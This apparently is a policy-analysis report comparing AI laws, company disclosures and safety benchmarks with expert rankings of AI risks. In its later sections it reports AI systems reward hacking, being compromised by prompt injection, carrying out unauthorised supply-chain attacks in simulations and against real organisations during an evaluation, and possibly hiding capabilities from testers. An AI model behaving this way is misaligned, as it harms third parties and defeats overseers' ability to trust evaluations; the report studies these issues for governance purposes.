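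The breach revealed more about the law. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* points out that AI companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI took about a month to tell the government after discovering the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting. So the proposal to require reporting addresses the problem the breach exposed, even though almost nobody was harmed.

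The other responses also fit the events that prompted them reasonably well. OpenAI improved its containment and monitoring after a containment failure, and the American government gave itself time to patch systems after learning that a model could find thousands of flaws. This makes panic an unlikely explanation. But an event is evidence only about the risk it involves. Mythos gave officials a reason to work harder on hacking, but it didn't show whether an extra hour was better spent on hacking or on biology.

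### Flaws found and flaws exploited

There is now very strong evidence that AI can find software flaws, but it is harder to show how much harm has resulted. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), Mozilla said that Mythos had found far more flaws of familiar kinds in Firefox, but no new kinds. The centre also noted that Mythos often got stuck in more complex networks, especially where barriers separated office computers from industrial equipment, and needed further prompting to continue. Existing defences still slow down attackers who use AI if they are set up properly.

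Counting the flaws that attackers exploit would measure harm more closely, but the share they exploit can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and that attackers exploit 1 percent of each year's flaws. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000, but the share stays the same.

Attackers would have exploited twice as many flaws, 1,000 instead of 500, even though the share of discovered flaws they exploited stayed at 1 percent. They would have kept pace as discoveries doubled, so the steady percentage would understate the problem and would not prove that the alarm about hacking was exaggerated.

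Even the number of exploited flaws wouldn't measure harm, because one flaw might expose a million medical records while another lets a vandal change the text on a shop's website. The number also wouldn't show whether the attackers used AI or would have found the same flaws without it. Defenders sometimes find flaws first, as Mozilla did with Mythos, so a rise in recorded flaws is partly a sign of progress.

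If Anthropic's limits on Mythos and OpenAI's limits on Astra worked, the lack of a catastrophe in 2026 is partly a result of the attention, so it doesn't show that the attention was unnecessary. The thousands of flaws that Mythos found justify serious concern about hacking, but they don't show that AI-assisted hacking has already done more damage than other uses of AI.

### Does media attention produce AI laws?

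There is little quantitative evidence on how far public events have steered attention in AI. No study seems to convincingly isolate the effect of news coverage or public interest on AI legislation, and doing so would be difficult. Governments became much more active after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but news coverage, public interest and the models' abilities all grew at about the same time. A statistical link between coverage and laws could mean that journalists influence legislators, or that both respond to better models.

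The history of the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to separate the effect of public attention from that of new information. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had become popular. Public attention seems to have shaped the law, but legislators also learned from ChatGPT that one model could do thousands of tasks, which the original proposal hadn't provided for.

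Counting laws would also mix up how much attention AI gets with what regulators have the legal power to do. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT within months of its release because it could use existing privacy law, while the EU needed years to agree on its AI-specific rules. Italy's faster action doesn't necessarily mean that Italians were more worried about AI than other Europeans.

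A better test would need cases in which attention changed while the models and the harm stayed the same. The Medicare breach comes close, because the publicity came three months after the harm. It suggests that publicity can speed up and toughen a law that a government is already preparing. But it is hard to generalise from one country's unfinished legislation, and a fair test would also have to include similar breaches that companies never disclosed.

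## Do laws and policies cover the risks experts rank as most severe?

In 1987, the EPA could compare its programmes with a risk ranking by its own staff. The closest equivalent for AI is a survey from late 2025. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do over the next five years. Researchers have also counted how many laws and policies address the same 24 risks, so a rough comparison is possible.

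### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

The risks come from an MIT catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. The risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

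For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
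| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

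| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

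"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries race to build AI at the expense of safety. "Power centralisation" means whoever owns or controls powerful AI gains wealth and power at everyone else's expense. "Weapons and cyberattacks" overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", but it requires a person who uses AI to attack, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and AI systems that cause mass harm on their own.

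Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Even with mitigation, all 24 stayed at 5 percent or more, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Average severity is also a poor measure of expected harm, because each level is far worse than the one below it. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people and a risk that is equally likely to kill nobody or 2 million would both score 3, but the second has 20,000 times as many expected deaths.

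The chance of catastrophe is a better guide than average severity, and it changes the ranking. AI misalignment, where a system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it, isn't in the top five by average severity, but the experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information.

### Do the probabilities add up?

If 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each have a 5 percent chance, and all 24 are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 is:

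1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89

The calculation uses the lowest figures consistent with the results. Using the experts' actual estimates for the top five raises the answer to 93 percent. In the mitigation scenario, it would still be about 80 percent.

No expert gave any of these numbers. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The true figure might be much lower than 89 percent for three reasons.

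One is overlap, because the same event can fall under several headings. If a company rushing to beat its rivals released a model that helped a terrorist make a virus, the formula could treat the resulting deaths as four separate disasters, under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure, another of the 24 risks.

Correlation between separate disasters has a similar effect. Slow AI progress or good government control would make most of the 24 risks less likely at the same time. If the correlation were as strong as possible, the other catastrophes would happen only in futures where dangerous capabilities had also caused one, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5 percent. The experts' individual estimates are therefore consistent with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5 percent to near certainty.

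The third possibility is that the experts overestimated the individual risks. Saeri and colleagues say the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but if every probability were a tenth as high, the formula would give 19 percent instead of 89 percent. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people.

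More than a year of the five-year period has passed without an obvious catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about who is right. At a constant rate, an 89 percent chance over five years is about 36 percent a year, so the first year would pass without a catastrophe almost two times out of three.

The ranking matters more than the total for choosing priorities. The ranking would still be correct if the experts exaggerated every risk by the same factor, but not if they exaggerated some risks much more than others, and there are reasons to think they did.

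### Who answered, and what they counted as a catastrophe

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks, and probably also more likely to complete a long survey about them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Almost half of those who gave their employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

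The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists in some fields overrate the risks they study more than specialists in others do, the ranking partly reflects how worried each field's specialists are.

One question avoided this problem by asking everyone to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 percent, and power centralisation second, with 24 percent. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. So the ratings of their own specialists don't fully explain why these three risks rank high. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th on this question, compared with 20th for severity.

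The bigger problem is that the scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies about a thousand times as much per casualty. An expert who thinks about money will therefore rate a risk "catastrophic" at a much lower level of harm than one who thinks about deaths. The scale also describes a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", but that is less than 0.1 percent of annual world output.

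This makes it hard to compare risks such as unemployment and weapons. The 11 percent chance of catastrophe from unemployment could mostly be a chance of a large but bearable economic loss, while the 12 percent chance from weapons could be a chance of mass death. Some of the other descriptions are even vaguer. "Authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues concede that it may be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

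Still, expert judgement may be the best available evidence for harms that haven't happened yet, because incident records can't show how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

### What a thousand governance documents cover

The AGORA archive, which belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains AI laws, regulations, standards and policies, including many that never took effect. Researchers from MIT and CSET used a language model to classify its documents by risk. CSET reports that they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. By April, the project had grown to over 1,000 documents, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

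The model gave each document a score from 1 to 3 for every risk. A 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means a brief mention and a 3 means that it describes specific measures in some detail. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these risks appear in the most and the fewest documents:

- Most: security of AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency.
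- Fewest: AI welfare, risks from many AI agents interacting, economic and cultural devaluation of human work, power centralisation, and environmental harm.

The MIT researchers acknowledge that most of the documents are American, that most of those are federal, and that many are only proposals. The model also tends to overstate coverage in documents that use the language of governance. For example, a document should count as covering "governance failure" only if it discusses how oversight could fail, but a model can easily award points to any document that sets up a committee. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that this category was too unreliable to include among the most covered risks.

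Six documents are also very few for testing a classifier that will process a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way and that the patterns are only indicative.

The heavy coverage of security mostly concerns protecting AI systems from attackers, such as someone who tampers with a model or steals data from it. AI that attacks other systems falls under a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks.

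The focus on security is partly due to how Congress makes AI law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were parts of the annual defence bills, and security was the risk they addressed most often. Legislators can attach provisions on military AI to a defence bill every year, but they have no similar annual bill for provisions on concentrated economic power.

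### Severity and coverage side by side

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the 684 federal documents in the archive that were active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Their counts can be set against the experts' answers:

| Risk | Top five for severity? | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
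|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | No | 5–10% | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 7% | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| False information | Yes | 5–10% | 91 | 25 |
| AI misalignment | No | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | No | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | 11% | 36 | 7 |
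| Power centralisation | Yes | 11% | 21 | 1 |

The category of weapons and cyberattacks has two possible counts because an appendix to the paper swaps its description with that of fraud. The numbering in MIT's original list suggests that the correct count is 160.

Four of the five risks that experts rank as most severe are in the better-covered half of the 24 risks. By number of documents, competitive dynamics ranks 4th, weapons and cyberattacks 7th or 10th, dangerous capabilities 9th and false information 11th. Federal policymakers have therefore not ignored most of the risks that worry experts. The clear exception is power centralisation, which ranks 21st, and only one of the 684 documents describes detailed measures against it.

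Coverage matches the experts' ratings less closely for the five risks that stay above 10 percent with mitigation. Environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation are among the least covered. Misalignment appears in as few documents as environmental harm, although the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe.

The figure for competitive dynamics may be too high. Many American officials describe AI as a race with China that the United States should win, and a classifier could misread support for the race as concern about its dangers. Only 41 of the 251 documents contain detailed measures.

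Coverage is thin even for risks that many documents mention. Only 6 percent of the federal documents describe detailed measures on dangerous capabilities. Just 38 documents mention toxic content, such as hate speech and child sexual abuse material, but 17 of those go into detail, the highest share for any risk. Legislators may find it easier to write specific rules when the harm is familiar and the victims are identifiable.

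### Are the neglected risks really neglected?

AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Competition authorities can act against an AI monopoly, environmental regulators can limit pollution from a data centre's generators, and unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, whether or not AI was the cause. A low count for a risk may therefore mean that older laws already deal with it.

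The counts can make a sector look less regulated than it is. Hung and colleagues found the largest mismatch in finance, which experts rated "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks but which appears in fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad type of risk. Yet banks and insurers were already among the most heavily regulated businesses before anyone wrote AI rules for them. Hung and colleagues note this, but they doubt that general rules fully address new problems such as decisions that nobody can explain.

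Existing laws may also fail to address the risk that AI takes power away from ordinary people. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that people have influence partly because governments and employers need their work and consent. If AI could replace much of that work, a strike or a boycott would be less of a threat. Competition law could break up a dominant AI company, but this would do little for workers if the resulting companies didn't need them either.

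Power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm are also outcomes in society, not capabilities of a model, and competitive dynamics depend on how companies and governments behave. An evaluator can test whether a model finds software flaws, but can't learn from testing a model how wealth will be distributed in 2030. A testing institute that ignores inequality may be leaving it to the people who set taxes.

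However, some of these outcomes depend on capabilities that evaluators could measure. A model that does most office work cheaply would greatly affect unemployment and the distribution of power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give special attention to whether AI can automate AI research, but their lists of severe risks have no threshold for automating accountancy or office administration.

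The gap for misalignment is harder to explain away, because misalignment concerns the AI systems themselves and older laws were not written with it in mind. Part of the gap may come from the classification, since the definition of dangerous capabilities also includes harm by misaligned systems. Part of it is probably out of date, because the federal documents stop in January 2026, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The federal count also excludes the EU's Code of Practice, which covers loss of control.

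The Code's mandatory list covers much of what the experts feared most, but it includes neither concentrated power nor racing between developers.

### A mention is not enforcement

Counting documents gives a short paragraph in a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order. Even among the documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified as "hard law", meaning legally binding rules, only 43 percent had been enacted, while 46 percent were defunct and the rest were still proposals. Enacted laws can also be weak. The Emerging Technology Observatory examined 147 measures and found that most of them fund programmes, commission studies or bring people together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

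The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only about 2 percent of the scores were a 3, almost all for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The scores are one person's judgements and predate the EU AI Office's enforcement powers.

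Economic risks scored lowest in this exercise, at 0.30, which agrees with the federal counts. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, although misalignment is rare in the federal documents. This is probably because the 21 documents include the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which discuss alignment and control at length. So whether misalignment looks neglected depends on whether one counts these companies' voluntary promises.

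The author attributes this to rules following what institutions already know how to do. AI companies can test models and publish the results, so the people who write documents about AI ask for that. Addressing job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. The author adds that no company will write binding rules against its own market dominance. This plausibly explains why the documents omit power, and it resembles the advantage that established programmes had at the EPA.

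### Large companies name other risks

The same pattern appears outside government. In a companion study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of the 24 risks. They found no significant relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Among the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. None acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation.

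This is less alarming than it sounds for most of these companies, because they use annual reports to tell investors what could hurt the business, and a food manufacturer has little reason to discuss whether AI could help someone build a weapon. The results are more troubling for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, which developers are better placed to reduce than anyone else. However, the sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out several developers of the most capable models, and some of those developers discuss misalignment at length.

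### Where would more attention help?

A severe risk with little coverage isn't necessarily the best target for a new law. The experts estimated how bad each risk was, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. The difference between their two scenarios gives a rough idea of how much they thought practical measures could achieve. They estimated that mitigation would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misalignment and 7 for power centralisation.

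By this measure, the well-covered risks are also the ones where effort would do the most good, so federal attention looks better placed than it does when judged by severity alone. Misalignment and power centralisation look somewhat neglected, because effort there could do nearly as much good but far fewer documents cover them.

The evidence for this is weak, because a risk that starts higher can fall by more, and each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would involve. An expert who pictured better security at AI companies might expect a large effect on cyberattacks and none on the distribution of wealth, while one who pictured new taxes might expect the reverse.

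## Do the tests measure the capabilities that the rules name?

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess four risks, but it also lists many capabilities and propensities that they should consider, such as evading human oversight and making things up. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether popular public benchmarks test for them. It turned the Code's list into 22 categories (13 capabilities and nine propensities) and sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into them. A question could fit several categories or none.

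There were too many questions to sort by hand, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted them. Experts labelled 597 of the questions themselves to check its work. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
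| Making things up (hallucination) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
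| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column is the share of each benchmark's questions that fall into a category, averaged over the six benchmarks so that the largest doesn't dominate. The shares for hallucination and unreliability add up to almost 93 percent, but together the two categories cover a smaller share of the questions because many questions have both labels. The shares for all 22 categories add up to about 136 percent.

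The kappa scores are good, but they mainly reflect the common categories. If there are only 17 weapons questions, a random sample of 597 would most likely contain none. Even if the model had missed nine out of ten, making the true number 170, the sample would probably contain at most one. So the experts had little chance of noticing if the model overlooked questions about weapons or self-replication.

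The large question counts overstate how well the tests cover these capabilities. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the model counted them because a wrong answer to a factual question can pass for a hallucination. Most of the 813 misalignment questions are about ethical theories. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, the model labelled 1,852 as tests of hallucination, 1,855 as tests of reliability and 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. These near-identical counts suggest that it gave all three labels to the same questions.

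Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks cover the Code's four mandatory risks. They put coverage at 88 percent for harmful manipulation and under 2 percent for each of the others. But the manipulation figure includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

### Why zero questions doesn't mean zero tests

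None of the six benchmarks in the study was designed to test whether a model can help build a weapon or escape control. MMLU supplies 59 percent of the questions, and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, supplies another 30 percent. The rest cover common sense, difficult reasoning, popular misconceptions and expert knowledge.

The choice of benchmarks also made the gap look bigger. Prandi and colleagues started from benchmarks that five large developers had reported using. Their list included SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, but they left it out of the final six and included Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in none of the company reports they had reviewed. A single specialised test can change the count a lot. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the American government, has 600 questions, about 35 times as many as the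 17 in the study.

Counting questions is also a poor way to measure effort. A simulated attack on a company network may take its designers months to build and an AI agent hours to complete, but it would count as one item, the same as a multiple-choice question about geography.

Tests already existed for some of the categories with no questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself, in spring 2025, a few months before Bench-2-CoP appeared. AISI has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and how well monitoring systems detect sabotage by coding agents. OpenAI's safety reports include tests of whether a model can speed up AI research.

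Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use confidential tests by outside groups. They argue that this supports their point, because a company can't show the public that it complies with the Code by citing tests the public can't see. This conclusion is reasonable but much narrower than saying that nobody tests these capabilities.

### What governments and companies test now

AISI has the broadest published programme of any government institute covered here. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by then, but had shared most of the results only with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our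 first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it also published work on fraud, on whether agents can break out of a test environment and on whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked.

The American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes it easier to measure what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

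Recent published results include one each for biology, hacking and autonomy:

- **Biology:** NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.
- **Hacking:** British and American testers gave Kimi K3, another Chinese model, 41 tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while leading American models did so on 20 tasks, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.
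- **Autonomy:** AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The hacking test measures a capability, the autonomy test a propensity, and the biology test a safeguard. NIST points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. So the biology result helps in judging how carefully the developer prepared the model, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

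Companies' own safety reports, or system cards, cover similar topics, and OpenAI's cover its three Tracked Categories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of such reports, recorded that Anthropic tested its models' hacking abilities even though its scaling policy set no formal threshold for them. A company can therefore test a capability regularly without any rule for what happens when a model scores high.

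Independent groups have started to compare models from many developers. Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, tracks 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks that iAfrica's report describes concern how models behave as agents.

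One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time. The tracker's results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

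Even the lowest of these rates may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 100 a day and took 0.8 percent of them, it would cheat five or six times a week. But the reward-hacking benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so it's uncertain whether that rate would hold in ordinary work.

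The tracker fills part of the gap that Bench-2-CoP found, since the Code lists misalignment among the propensities to examine and cheating on a task is a simple form of misalignment. The gap is smaller for hacking and biology than for the other two mandatory risks, manipulation and loss of control. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) described cybersecurity tests as quite mature, but tests of manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. One of his examples for manipulation is an OpenAI test in which an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money. The test is easy to repeat, but a model that can fool another model can't necessarily fool a person.

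### How far from the harm do researchers measure?

Tests of older ethical concerns have a different weakness. They are plentiful, but few measure what happens to people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 academic papers and found 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They recorded which part of a system each one examines:

| What the measure examines | Share of the 791 measures |
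|---|---|
| The model | 57.3% |
| Its output | 42.6% |
| The interaction between users and output | 25.4% |
| The data or input | 16.2% |

Some measures examine more than one part, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. A quarter of the measures examine interaction with users, which is not negligible, but they are unevenly spread across the principles. Nearly all measures of trust examine the interaction, often by asking users how much they trust the system. Fairness has the most measures of any principle, and 87.5 percent of them examine the model or its output.

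A typical output measure is the HONEST score, the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It can show that a model produces insults, but not who reads them or how they are affected. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

In the persuasion experiments, one open conversation with a chatbot changed opinions far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion. A test of the chatbot's arguments alone could not have predicted this, because the difference depended on how people used the chatbot.

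Only 26.9 percent of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. One of the better-known criteria, a rule of thumb for discrimination, is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most advantaged group's. Without such a criterion, an auditor can report that one hiring model is more biased than another but can't say whether either is acceptable. The same gap between testing and setting a threshold exists for dual-use chemistry.

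The review is partly out of date, because its main database search ended in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It also covers only academic measures, so it can't show what companies or governments test. Measuring a model rather than its users can be reasonable. An engineer repairing a biased model needs to know which part causes the problem, and preventing a catastrophe requires tests that detect the danger before anyone is harmed. But a good score on a component isn't evidence that people are safe.

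### The cost of a good test

A multiple-choice benchmark costs very little to rerun, though it may be expensive to write. A developer can give the same questions to each new model, mark the answers automatically and compare the score with its rivals' scores. This helps explain why exam questions are so common in company reports even though they reveal little about the risks in the Code.

Testing whether a model helps a novice make a weapon is much harder. The most direct method is a human trial, in which some participants use the model, others use only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and experts compare the groups' results. Researchers must recruit participants, pay experts and choose a task that resembles making a weapon without teaching anyone to make one. By the time they finish, the developer may have released a better model.

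Even then, the results may be hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they include, what they compare the model with, how they score the answers and which results they treat as worrying. One study could find that a model is dangerous and another that it is safe simply because the first recruited biology students and the second recruited people who had never been in a laboratory.

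An agent that works for hours also uses a lot of computation, so evaluators usually set a limit. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, which tasks it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. A tester who sets a low limit may therefore conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed more computation. AISI has released a tool that stops running a test once the result is precise enough, which leaves more computation for tests whose results are still uncertain.

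Agent tests can also be dangerous, so they need security precautions that multiple-choice tests don't. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and has since strengthened the security of its test environment.

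Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good questions are becoming more expensive too. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between the best AI models is:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that all models get right or all get wrong doesn't show which models are better. The last term, z, measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data, and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the question is useless. As models improve, only very hard questions remain informative, and few experts can write them.

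They also explain why private companies would write too few of these questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new set costs $1 million to write and is worth $3 million to society, because regulators, customers and researchers can all use the results. A company that can collect only 20 percent of that value, or $600,000, would lose money on the set and probably wouldn't write it. Public funding could cover the $400,000 shortfall.

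The argument is plausible, but the model only assumes that the cost of harder questions rises at an increasing rate. The evidence on the scarcity of experts comes from one labour platform, micro1. In the model, the value of a question also depends on how well it separates AI models, which isn't the only purpose of a safety test. If every leading AI model passes a test of dangerous knowledge, the test no longer ranks them, but it still shows that they all have the knowledge.

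Biology shows the limits of this defence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological tests in recent model reports, and that models had rapidly reached top scores on all of them. Some of these benchmarks try to test practical laboratory skills, but Epoch AI doubts that they capture enough of the complexity of real work to show what high scores mean for the risk of an attack. A test that is easy to run can therefore prompt concern without showing whether the danger is real.

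Vanschoren proposes limiting the cost by testing in two stages. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive capability tests, and only the more capable models, or those meant for high-risk uses, would take the expensive ones. Because less capable models can still have dangerous tendencies, he would add quick checks for manipulation and loss of control to the first stage. But he considers the tests in these two areas the least developed, and a model that wrongly passed might never be tested further.

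Cost only partly explains what gets tested. Tests for weapons and hacking are among the most expensive, yet they are common because governments and companies are willing to pay for them. According to FedScoop, Scale AI asked the government which national security area to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Cost probably matters most for capabilities that no well-funded institution prioritises, since those are likely to get only cheap tests.

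### What outsiders can check when tests are secret

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A model may learn published questions during training and then score well without having the underlying skill, which is why Scale AI doesn't release the DualChem questions. A detailed biology test could also give useful information to someone planning an attack. But Epoch AI thinks this danger probably doesn't fully explain why companies reveal so little about their biological tests.

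Outsiders can still read a company's report to see whether it mentions a capability, what kind of test the company used and whether it tested the version it released. They can also run public benchmarks on any model they can use, as Gray Swan does. With open-weight models, they can remove the safeguards before testing.

Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are hard enough, or whether the company left out an unfavourable result. They also can't repeat a test on an unreleased model or on a version without safeguards. A low score is especially difficult to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, have run out of computation or be hiding what it can do.

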